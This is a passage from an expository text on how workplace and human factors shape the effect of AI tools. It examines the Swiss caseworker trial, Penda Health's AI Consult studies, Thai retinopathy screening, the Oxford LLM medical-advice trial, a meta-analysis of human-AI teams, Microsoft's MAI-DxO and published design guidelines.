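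*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a 2005 trial in Switzerland in which caseworkers ignored a tool's suggestions. In 21 employment offices, half of the regular caseworkers, chosen at random, got access to a new system that predicted how many months of stable work each jobseeker would have in the next year under each kind of programme. For one jobseeker, it predicted 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 after a computer course and 2.7 after a course on job search. The system showed the best options in green and the worst in red. Caseworkers got a one-hour introduction, remained completely free to choose, and gained nothing by following the advice.

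Caseworkers who could see the predictions looked at them for only 37 per cent of their jobseekers, and 15 per cent of these caseworkers never looked at any. The researchers also calculated recommendations for the comparison group's jobseekers but hid these from the caseworkers. In both groups, the caseworker's choice matched the top recommendation for 12 per cent of jobseekers and one of the statistically best options for 29 per cent. The low match in the comparison group rules out the possibility that caseworkers already agreed with the system and had no need to change.

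Behncke and colleagues suspect that caseworkers trusted their own experience more than the voluntary tool, or feared that it would later become compulsory. Canada had abandoned a similar system before trying it in the field, partly because caseworkers saw it as a threat to their jobs. The Swiss caseworkers may also have had different goals from those of the law, which emphasises a rapid return to work, and the system, which counted months of employment. In a survey, only about 25 per cent named a rapid return to work as their main aim for low-skilled clients, while about 40 per cent named improving the client's personal situation.

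Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers to follow the recommendations during a pilot. This would at least show whether the recommendations were any good, which the trial couldn't do because so few people used them. But a bonus would also reward caseworkers for following bad advice, and it would remove much of the benefit of having a caseworker who knows the client.

### How Penda Health redesigned AI Consult

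Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, had a similar problem and put much more work into solving it. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and then treat almost every kind of complaint. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built AI Consult, which uses an LLM to check the clinician's notes for possible errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper.

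In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to ask for comments on a visit. They used it in about 60 per cent of visits. Penda's quality team reviewed the responses in 100 random cases, gave 85 of them one of the top two marks on a five-point scale, and found none unsafe. But clinicians often didn't act on advice that was correct and practical, so Penda had more to gain from changing how the advice reached them than from improving the advice.

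The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Its designers first considered having it check the notes when the patient leaves for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version checks each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moves to another field. Early tests revealed a loop in which dismissing one alert set off a check of half-written notes, which produced another alert.

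The team also had to decide what counted as a serious alert. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, always counted. Gaps in the patient's history were harder to classify, because the LLM's alerts about them were often reasonable, but dealing with them all would have changed the clinics' habits too much. Penda made the threshold for these gaps more lenient so that clinicians wouldn't start to ignore the alerts.

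Results appear as a traffic light. Green means no concerns. Yellow is a bell that clinicians can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing, although they can still reject the advice. An early design had only the red pop-ups. The team added yellow for less serious problems, and green because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

When Penda's staff watched clinicians at work, they found that heavy use had made the tool too slow to help during a visit, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also chose a fast model, GPT-4o, because it considered quick feedback more important than the subtler answers that slower reasoning models can give.

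### The active rollout

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians on 30 January 2025. For the first month they had training but no further encouragement. The tool ran invisibly for the other half, so Penda could compare the share of visits in each group that ended with a red warning still in place. At first the rate was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, so giving people access had changed little, as in Switzerland.

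From March, Penda did more to encourage clinicians to use the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Managers told each clinician how often their visits ended with a red warning and how they ranked among their peers, which surprised many of them. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so coaches asked them to write during the visit. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the rest. The share that started with one also fell, from 45 to 35 per cent, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

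The study reported a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups as listed add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors.

| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction during the active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
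| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57 to 49 per 100 visits, and diagnostic errors from about 35 to 29.

The underlying model stayed the same, so the larger effects from March onwards are some of the best evidence that the workplace changes what a model achieves. Korom and colleagues credit the active rollout, but Penda had also spent the first month improving the prompts, thresholds and speed, and clinicians had gained a month's practice. The difference between the two periods is also uncertain. A rough test based on the published confidence intervals gives p = 0.07 for treatment errors and p = 0.18 for diagnostic errors, and the effect on choosing tests was slightly smaller in the later period.

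Another difficulty is that the doctors rated the notes, which AI Consult also reads. A clinician who asks about a cough but doesn't write down the answer seems to have taken a poor history. The tool would prompt that clinician to write more, and the rating would improve even if the patient got the same care. By the end, notes in the AI Consult group were longer, at about 600 characters against 490. Better notes can't easily explain why the doctors also found fewer wrong prescriptions. But two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

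When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians had AI Consult weren't feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference wasn't significant, and about 60 per cent of patients didn't respond. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda afterwards than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9 against 12.3 per cent), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

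### The randomised trial

A stricter test began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for the same symptoms, unexpected emergency or higher-level care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Family doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as failures.

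Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. The *odds ratio* is the odds of failure with the tool divided by the odds without it, so a figure below 1 favours the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, it was 0.77 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13). The trial therefore didn't show that the tool prevents treatment failures.

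Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes. Among 2,000 visits that the panel reviewed, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the trial found no clear improvement in how clinicians managed particular conditions, including whether they used antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnosed high blood pressure or referred malnourished children to a nutritionist. Some of these patient groups were small, so the trial could have missed real improvements, but the results add to the doubt about how far better notes lead to better care.

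### Why the crude and adjusted figures disagree

Slightly more patients had treatment failures with the tool than without it, and the raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08. The adjusted ratio is 0.77, which indicates lower odds of failure with the tool. A likely reason for the difference is that the researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, which left the two groups of patients unevenly spread across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9 per cent of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2 per cent and 13 per cent respectively.

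This can reverse a result. Suppose one clinic treats sicker patients than another, and the tool prevents a quarter of the failures at both.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
| Both clinics | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) |

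The tool helps at each clinic but appears to do harm overall, because most of the patients who got it were at the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing the underlying failure rate to differ between clinics and between clinicians. This explanation of their result is inferred from the patient numbers, and confirming it would require the failure rate at each clinic. A few clinicians with unusually many failures could have had a similar effect.

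The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it depends heavily on the statistical model, since the trial recorded only 196 failures. The estimated effect favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. News coverage can also hide the disagreement between the adjusted figure and the raw count. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant. Eight more patients had failures in the AI Consult group than in the comparison group, but a reader of that report would naturally assume there were fewer.

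### What clinicians did with red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 92 per cent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4 per cent somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel considered the clinicians' choice justified in only 28.4 per cent of cases.

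The panel must have disapproved of at least 521 of the 805 cases in which clinicians followed the advice partly or not at all, even if it also disapproved of every case in which they followed it fully. This looks like widespread underreliance on good advice, and it may be one reason patients' outcomes barely changed. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement to promote use of the tool, because they wanted to see how it worked under ordinary conditions.

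However, the panel judged the cases from records, while the clinicians saw the patients in person. In Korom and colleagues' survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient vomited everything. Others wanted the tool to take into account which drugs were available locally. A clinician who followed half the advice may have known that the patient couldn't get the drugs recommended in the other half.

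An override is hard to interpret without knowing the person's reason. The child-welfare workers whom Guo and colleagues describe overrode a risk tool because it predicted later foster care, while they were looking for children in immediate danger. Counting their overrides would show low compliance, but not whether overriding the tool was better for the child. Penda's measure has the same weakness, because a visit can end in red when the clinician missed the alert, didn't bother to read it or had a good reason to disagree. Penda sensibly used the figure to find out which of these had happened. Rewarding low scores would have encouraged clinicians to avoid red results even when they had good reason to disagree with the tool.

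### Why better decisions might not reach patients

One explanation is that primary care leaves little room to improve outcomes within two weeks. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many common conditions get better by themselves. About 98 per cent of patients in both groups had no treatment failure. Penda's clinics also had regular audits and feedback before they adopted AI Consult, so their clinicians may have made fewer mistakes for the tool to correct than clinicians elsewhere.

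The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2 to 1 per cent, which would have been remarkable for a tool that only comments on notes. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Michigan Public.

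Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, he would have gone home, and he might well have seemed no worse two weeks later. The trial's main outcome could miss a benefit like this, though we can't tell from one case how often that happens.

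The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. Penda's clinicians share buildings and talk to one another, and one clinician in the earlier study said that better notes had a "ripple effect" on colleagues without the tool. The trial started just after that study in the same network, so some of the comparison group may have used AI Consult before and remembered what they learned. Either effect would make the tool look less useful than it is.

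### Eye clinics in Thailand

The setting can also affect a model before anyone sees its output. Google developed a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used it at 11 Thai clinics. They found that the image quality the system required conflicted with what nurses could produce with limited resources.

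Lighting varied between clinics, and the system rejected some blurred or dark photographs as "ungradable", which frustrated nurses who thought them good enough. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, poor internet connections also delayed screening and sometimes forced clinics to reschedule appointments.

Much of the burden fell on patients, who never used the system themselves. The original study plan required everyone with an ungradable photograph to see an eye specialist, which could mean a long journey, a missed day's work and worry about a disease they might not have. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that after seeing this, the team changed the plan so that specialists reviewed the photograph alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to come. The change required no improvement to the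 model. Beede also reports that, with the system, nurses could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a later study in Thailand, at nine primary care sites in the national screening programme, where the system gave results and referral advice on the spot. Its results don't cover people who couldn't have either eye photographed, because the study excluded them. A published comment, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, accepts that the system is robust but treats the lessons about feasibility and the delivery of care as more valuable. It lists possible advantages, such as patients keeping more of their referral appointments, among the unanswered questions. As at Penda, researchers had better evidence about the system's output than about what happened to patients afterwards.

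### Two sepsis systems with opposite records

Similar sepsis alerts have had different results. The Epic Sepsis Model did badly when outsiders tested it, but Liu and colleagues cite a different system whose introduction was followed by lower mortality. They also cite early-warning systems that led to more treatment and, in at least one case, worked at a second location.

Better preparation of the staff may partly explain the better results. But the two systems used different models in different hospitals, and the Epic model failed to flag most cases of sepsis, which coaching the staff could not have fixed. The favourable result comes from comparing deaths before and after the system arrived, so other changes at the hospital could also have contributed. The two cases show that a buyer can learn very little from the label "sepsis alert", but they don't show how much of the difference was due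 to the workplace.

### Testing the premise

The Swiss trial and Penda's first month are good evidence that a workplace can prevent a usable model from having much effect, which supports the premise about social context. In both, staff could see the predictions but mostly carried on as before, and the same may have happened in Wisconsin's schools. Penda then showed that an employer can change this, as its clinicians went on to leave fewer warnings unresolved and write better notes.

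The effect of AI Consult on patients is still unknown. The trial's results are compatible with a worthwhile benefit, but better notes do not prove that patients gained. Fitting a tool carefully into a workplace can get people to use it, but the tool must also improve decisions that affect what happens to patients.

None of these studies shows that the workplace matters as much as the model, because none varied both. Penda could vary both fairly easily, because it built AI Consult to work with different models. It could give some clinicians a stronger model, some the weekly coaching, some both and some neither. Counting wrong prescriptions would need far fewer patients than counting treatment failures, and would depend less on how well clinicians write.

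The comparison would also have to include costs. The LLM cost about 4 cents per patient in the trial. If the best estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, that is $8 for each failure prevented, which would be very cheap. But that figure leaves out the engineers, the coaches and the clinicians' time. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, a difference that would add up to about 57 hours for every 1,000 patients. In the 2026 trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. A clinic whose staff see five or six patients an hour would need to know which result to expect before deciding whether it had enough staff time to use the tool.

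## Whether people and models together do better than either alone

Penda's trials compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who didn't, so they could show whether the tool helped clinicians. They couldn't show whether clinicians added anything to the tool, because AI Consult never treated a patient by itself. To find that out, researchers need to score the person alone, the model alone and the two together on the same cases.

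*Joint performance* is how well a person and a model do together, compared with each alone. Researchers call it *complementarity* when the pair does better than either alone. In the earlier 100-case example, the pair got 78 cases right, more than the person's 60 but fewer than the model's 80, so it did not achieve complementarity.

Comparing people and models together with either alone gives the most direct evidence on the claim that human factors matter "as much as the model". The comparison keeps the model the same and changes only whether people use it, so the effect can be compared with the gain from a better model. But researchers choose the problem and the goal before the experiment starts, so the results mostly concern the premises about trust and social context.

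### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gaps between how well a model does alone and how well people do when using it. The Oxford team worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms at home and work out what was wrong and what to do. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked, such as a search engine.

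| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same LLMs | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The models could answer the first question correctly almost every time, yet people with an LLM did no better than the control group on either measure. This is good evidence for the modest reading of the thesis, that human factors are necessary.

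The trial also allows a rough comparison between the models' own errors and the losses when people used them. In identifying conditions, the models alone scored 5 points short of perfect, but the score fell by at least 60 points when people used them. In choosing a course of action, the models alone were wrong in about 44 per cent of cases, and the score fell by at least another 12 points when people used them. The course of action probably matters more to a patient, since someone who goes straight to hospital with a brain haemorrhage doesn't need to know its name. The two losses may not simply add up, but people's use of the models looks like a far bigger problem than the models' own errors in identifying conditions, and a smaller one in choosing a course of action.

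### Where the information was lost

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. According to Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), a press release about the trial, participants often gave the LLM incomplete or incorrect information, and the LLM sometimes gave them misleading or incorrect information. Chatbots also often mixed good and poor recommendations, and people struggled to tell them apart.

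The LLMs' answers could change dramatically with a user's choice of words, for example if the user mentioned a trip to Saudi Arabia or a headache that had developed "suddenly". A doctor would react to those details too, because a sudden, severe headache can be a sign of bleeding on the brain. But a user who doesn't know that such details matter may leave them out, while a doctor knows to ask about them.

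Thirty conversations are too few to show how much information was lost at each step, which matters because the steps need different remedies. If the LLM suggested the right condition and the user chose another, the problem was reliance. If the user never mentioned the crucial symptom, the failure came before the LLM gave any advice. The premise about trust doesn't cover this second failure, because it concerns what people do with a model's output. Anyone defending the thesis should probably add that a system also depends on what people tell it.

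Bean and colleagues also found that the usual tests, multiple-choice medical questions and conversations with simulated patients, did not predict these failures. A developer could therefore have seen excellent test results before release.

The trial is limited evidence about today's chatbots for two reasons. The participants were imagining an illness, whereas someone with a real headache can describe it from experience and has more reason to check the advice. The three LLMs also date from 2024 and are now far behind the best. More medical knowledge would have made little difference to identifying conditions, because the models alone already scored almost 95 per cent on that task. But a newer chatbot that asks for details the user has left out could do much better. Only a new trial with human users would show whether it does.

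### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two scores in standard deviations. A positive *g* means that the pair did better.

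| Person and model together, compared with | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, tasks where people created something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better than the model | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
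| The same, where the model was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Models usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the stronger of the two alone. Pairs outperformed both the person and the model mainly when the person was better than the model to begin with. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to how any particular pair will do.

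Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with experiments in which one research team used the same design for several tasks. The model was right 73 per cent of the time in each of the two tasks below.

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People could have scored 69 per cent on the hotel reviews without being able to tell good advice from bad, by following the model in a random 78 per cent or so of disagreements. Random choice can't explain the 90 per cent on birds, because mixing two sets of answers at random can't be expected to beat the better set. On that task, people must have recognised many of the model's mistakes.

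Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model. If so, a hospital can't make up for weak staff by giving them a strong model and letting them decide when to follow it, because judging the model's advice takes much the same knowledge as doing the work. This supports the premise that trust matters a great deal, but designers may have less influence over people's reliance on the model than they hope. The meta-analysis found no significant effect from showing people an explanation or the model's confidence, which fits the weak results of most remedies for overreliance.

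In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the model gave its input and a person then made the final decision. A team could instead give the model the parts of a task it does better and leave the rest to people, but only three of the experiments tried a fixed division of this kind. They found a small average gain (*g* = 0.22) with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the idea remains almost untested in these studies.

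Some pairs may also do better than either member alone when the model is more accurate than the person. *LungDiag* describes a model for diagnosing respiratory diseases from health records. On 110 records, its first choice had an F1 score of 0.745, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false diagnoses. The best score among nine respiratory physicians was 0.541, but with the model's help the physicians reached 0.834. The model scored 0.927 when its top three diagnoses counted, so its list often contained the right answer even when its first choice was wrong, and specialists may have been good at picking from the list. The reported significance test compares assisted physicians with unassisted ones, not with the model, so the evidence that physicians and model together beat the model alone is weaker than the evidence that the model helped the physicians.

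### What happens as models improve

The meta-analysis raises an awkward possibility for human-centred machine learning. If working together improves results when the person is better than the model and worsens them when the model is better, then as models improve, involving a person would worsen results on more tasks, and eventually on all of them.

The arithmetic is simple. Let *m* be the number of cases that only the model gets right and *u* the number that only the person gets right. If *s* is the person's switch score and *h* their hold score, then

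pair's score − model's score = *h* × *u* − (1 − *s*) × *m*.

The first term counts the model's mistakes that the person corrects, and the second counts the model's right answers that the person rejects. In the 100-case example, the result was 4 − 6 = −2.

Now suppose a new model gets 90 of the 100 cases right instead of 80, while the person alone still gets 60. Only the model is right in 34 cases, and only the person in 4. With the same switch and hold scores as before (80 and 40 per cent), the pair gets about 85 right, 5 fewer than the model alone. To match the new model, the person would need a switch score of about 95 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the old one. An organisation in this position could pay to train people to rely on the model more wisely, or it could let the model decide.

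However, the claim that "the human part matters less" is only partly true in the example. As the model improves, the most the person's own knowledge could add falls from 10 points to 4, but the damage done by their habits rises from 2 points to 5. As long as somebody can overrule the model, a better model makes their reliance on it more important to the result. The premise about trust becomes weaker only if the organisation removes the person from the decision.

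### Microsoft's diagnostic system

There is now strong evidence from medicine that models can outperform the people they are supposed to assist. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, which was published in *Science* on 22 October. The system works through a case step by step, deciding what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis.

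*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains the method. The researchers took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system saw two or three sentences about the patient and had to request everything else from an LLM called the Gatekeeper, which had the complete case file. Another LLM compared the final diagnosis with the published one and accepted it if the patient's treatment would have been largely the same.

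MAI-DxO has a single LLM play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to wasteful tests, and a fifth checks the group's work for consistency.

*Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, in the *Science* version, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of the difficult cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. Access to references made a substantial difference on the difficult cases, adding about 14 points to the physicians' score, but still left them 47 points behind the system.

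The 2025 results also offer a rare comparison between a better model and a better way of using one. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o solved 49 per cent of the cases and OpenAI's newer o3 solved 79 per cent. Putting a model inside MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across different companies' models. But accuracy rose less for better models, which is consistent with the objection, and o3's improvement from 78.6 to 81.9 per cent wasn't statistically significant. The main benefit for o3 was that the average bill for tests fell from $7,850 to $4,735.

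Models have also outperformed people on real cases, not only on published puzzles. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an April study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave an OpenAI reasoning model cases from Beth Israel's emergency department and graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. Across their experiments, the model matched and often outperformed doctors.

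### What these comparisons leave out

The *New England Journal* cases include no patients who were healthy or had something harmless. Nori and colleagues therefore couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that wasn't there, which matters a lot in ordinary practice, where most headaches are harmless. The emergency cases were more typical, but they were part of the same simulation.

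A more important gap is that the Gatekeeper was an ideal patient. It refused vague requests but answered any specific question accurately and in clinical language. If the AI system ordered a test the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper invented a result that fitted the case. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of its answers and found that none revealed the diagnosis, so the simulation seems fair. The physicians in the 2025 study used the same Gatekeeper, so its helpfulness alone can't explain why they did much worse.

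But participants in the Oxford trial had trouble with the step the Gatekeeper made easy. They left things out, got details wrong and didn't know which words mattered. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised older tests on similar grounds in a Reuters interview published by The Express Tribune as *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." MAI-DxO has to ask for its information, which is an advance on tests that supply a summary. It might also have asked the Oxford participants about the sudden headache. The MAI-DxO study can't confirm this, because it involved no patients who could have misunderstood the question. The April study used real patients, but they had already received treatment, so hospital staff had already gathered the information.

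In its next study, Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess interact with MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. If the system does nearly as well with those patients as it did with the Gatekeeper, the Oxford result will look more like a problem with older chatbots. If its accuracy falls sharply, the human side of the conversation will still be a main limit on what better models can do.

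The 21 physicians in the 2025 simulation also worked under unusual conditions. All were generalists, although in practice they would have referred many of these patients to specialists. They worked through a text chat and couldn't consult colleagues. EconoTimes notes that the *Science* study didn't include specialist teams either. The results show that MAI-DxO beats a generalist working alone, which matters a good deal for a remote clinic and less for a large hospital.

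The reported scores don't include physicians working with MAI-DxO. The system diagnosed 83 per cent of cases correctly and the physicians 36 per cent, but these scores don't show how many cases only the physicians got right. That number could be anywhere from none to 17 in every 100. If it is none, physicians who overruled the system could lower its score but not raise it, whereas if it is 17, a pair that always chose the better of their two diagnoses would get every case right. Microsoft presumably has the data to work this out for the cases that both attempted, and the result would be better evidence about the future of the physician's role than the headline scores are.

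### What remains when a person is removed

The people in the Oxford trial were the model's only source of information about the symptoms, and they had to decide whether to go to hospital. A better model can ask them better questions and give them clearer advice, but they can't be taken out of the decision as a reviewer can. The objection is therefore strongest where a professional checks a model's output and the data already exist, as with a fraud score or a scan. It is much weaker where the user both supplies the facts and acts on the answer, as with most questions people type into a chatbot.

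Even full automation would leave the premises about problem and goal largely unchanged. In the 2025 study, one version of MAI-DxO diagnosed 79.9 per cent of cases correctly at an average cost of $2,396, and another diagnosed 85.5 per cent at $7,184. The second version therefore costs about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. A more accurate model would change these figures, but someone would still have to decide how much a correct diagnosis is worth.

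Nori and colleagues also use cost as a proxy for things such as how invasive a test is and how long the result takes, and acknowledge that a practical system would have to consider patients' discomfort and risk directly. A biopsy and a scan might cost the same but be very different experiences for the patient. A hospital that spends its money on diagnosis has chosen the wrong problem if its patients wait months for treatment after a correct diagnosis.

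This reply may not hold forever, because a sufficiently capable system might detect that patients are waiting for surgery rather than a diagnosis, or alert a health insurer that spending is a poor measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues needed knowledge of health care and access to the data to find that second fault, and a model could have both. But the faults in a goal aren't always oversights. The colleges that split one poor student's scholarship among four wealthier applicants knew what they were trying to maximise, and a better model would have helped them maximise it.

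## Design guidelines and whether following them helps

A team designing a product can't run an experiment for every decision, so it often turns to published advice. A *guideline* is a short instruction that a designer can follow and a reviewer can check by looking at the product. For example, "Support efficient dismissal" means making it easy for users to ignore a suggestion they don't want. A *principle* is broader and leaves open what to build. Shneiderman's advice to combine high automation with high human control is a principle, because it doesn't settle whether a screen needs an undo button. A *legal duty* can be as vague as a principle, but it binds particular organisations from a particular date, and they can be fined for breaking it.

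### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues collected 168 recommendations from industry, the press and academic papers, and grouped them into 35 concepts. They dropped concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or not particular to AI. They wrote each remaining rule as an action of about three to ten words, starting with a verb and containing no conjunctions, because a reviewer can't give a clear verdict on a product that follows half a rule. The final 18 guidelines cover four stages of use.

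| Stage | One of the guidelines | A product that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| At first | Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | A music service introduced songs with "we think you'll like" |
| During use | Show contextually relevant information | A search for a film brought up local showings that day |
| When the system is wrong | Support efficient correction | A voice assistant showed "Tap to Edit" under a new reminder |
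| Over time | Convey the consequences of user actions | A social network explained that hiding an advert would affect later ones |

These examples come from a test in which 49 designers, researchers and other practitioners looked for each rule in 20 popular products. They recorded 313 cases of a product following a rule and 277 of a product breaking one, and found examples of nearly every rule in nearly every kind of product. Products often broke the rule about explaining what the system did. For example, one navigation app called its route the "best" without giving the criteria.

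Participants found the rules on social norms and social bias the least clear. One thought a navigation app couldn't be biased, while another noticed that such an app assumed every user could walk at a healthy person's speed. Amershi and colleagues then reworded nine rules and asked 11 experts to compare the versions. The experts preferred the new wording for all but one rule, though five still had some difficulty telling "what the system can do" from "how well" it can do it.

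This is good evidence that the rules are relevant and mostly clear to professionals, but it doesn't show that following them makes a product better. Amershi and colleagues also left out anything a reviewer can't see in the interface, and they accept that a system could follow every rule and still do serious harm. The health-cost algorithm, for example, could have explained its scores clearly and made them easy to dismiss, and still done harm because it predicted the wrong thing.

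### Google's Guidebook and advice for generative AI

Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, which draws on insights from over a hundred people, is closer to a textbook. It has six chapters, on user needs, data, mental models, explanation and trust, feedback and control, and errors, along with worksheets, case studies and design patterns that pair something to do with something to avoid. One pattern is to emphasise an app's benefits to users and avoid emphasising its technology. The first chapter covers how to decide whether AI suits the problem, which none of Microsoft's 18 rules addresses. However, *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) found that, of Google, Apple and Microsoft, only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines.

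Newer advice deals with systems that generate text or images. IBM has published six principles for these systems. *39 Principles for Designing Human–AI Interaction*, by syntaxstream, combines them with Google's advice in a list that includes showing where content comes from and designing for variability and imperfection. The same request can produce a different answer each time, so a designer might offer several drafts.

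Most of this advice consists of principles by the definitions above, because a reviewer couldn't tell by inspection whether someone has "designed for imperfection". Checkable rules are harder to write for a chatbot than for a step counter. A step counter's designer can easily make clear what it can do, but a chatbot will attempt almost any request. Even in 2019, participants said that a rule didn't apply more often for voice assistants than for any other type of product.

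### What teams do with the guidelines

*Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 31 people from 23 product teams who had used Google's Guidebook. They used it to design products, and also to teach colleagues and win arguments. One product manager said that tying a recommendation to a guideline made it stronger, because otherwise it could look like personal opinion. Eleven of the teams had written their own guidelines, often using the Guidebook as a benchmark, because they wanted examples from their own field. For instance, a designer working on medical diagnosis wanted examples from medical imaging.

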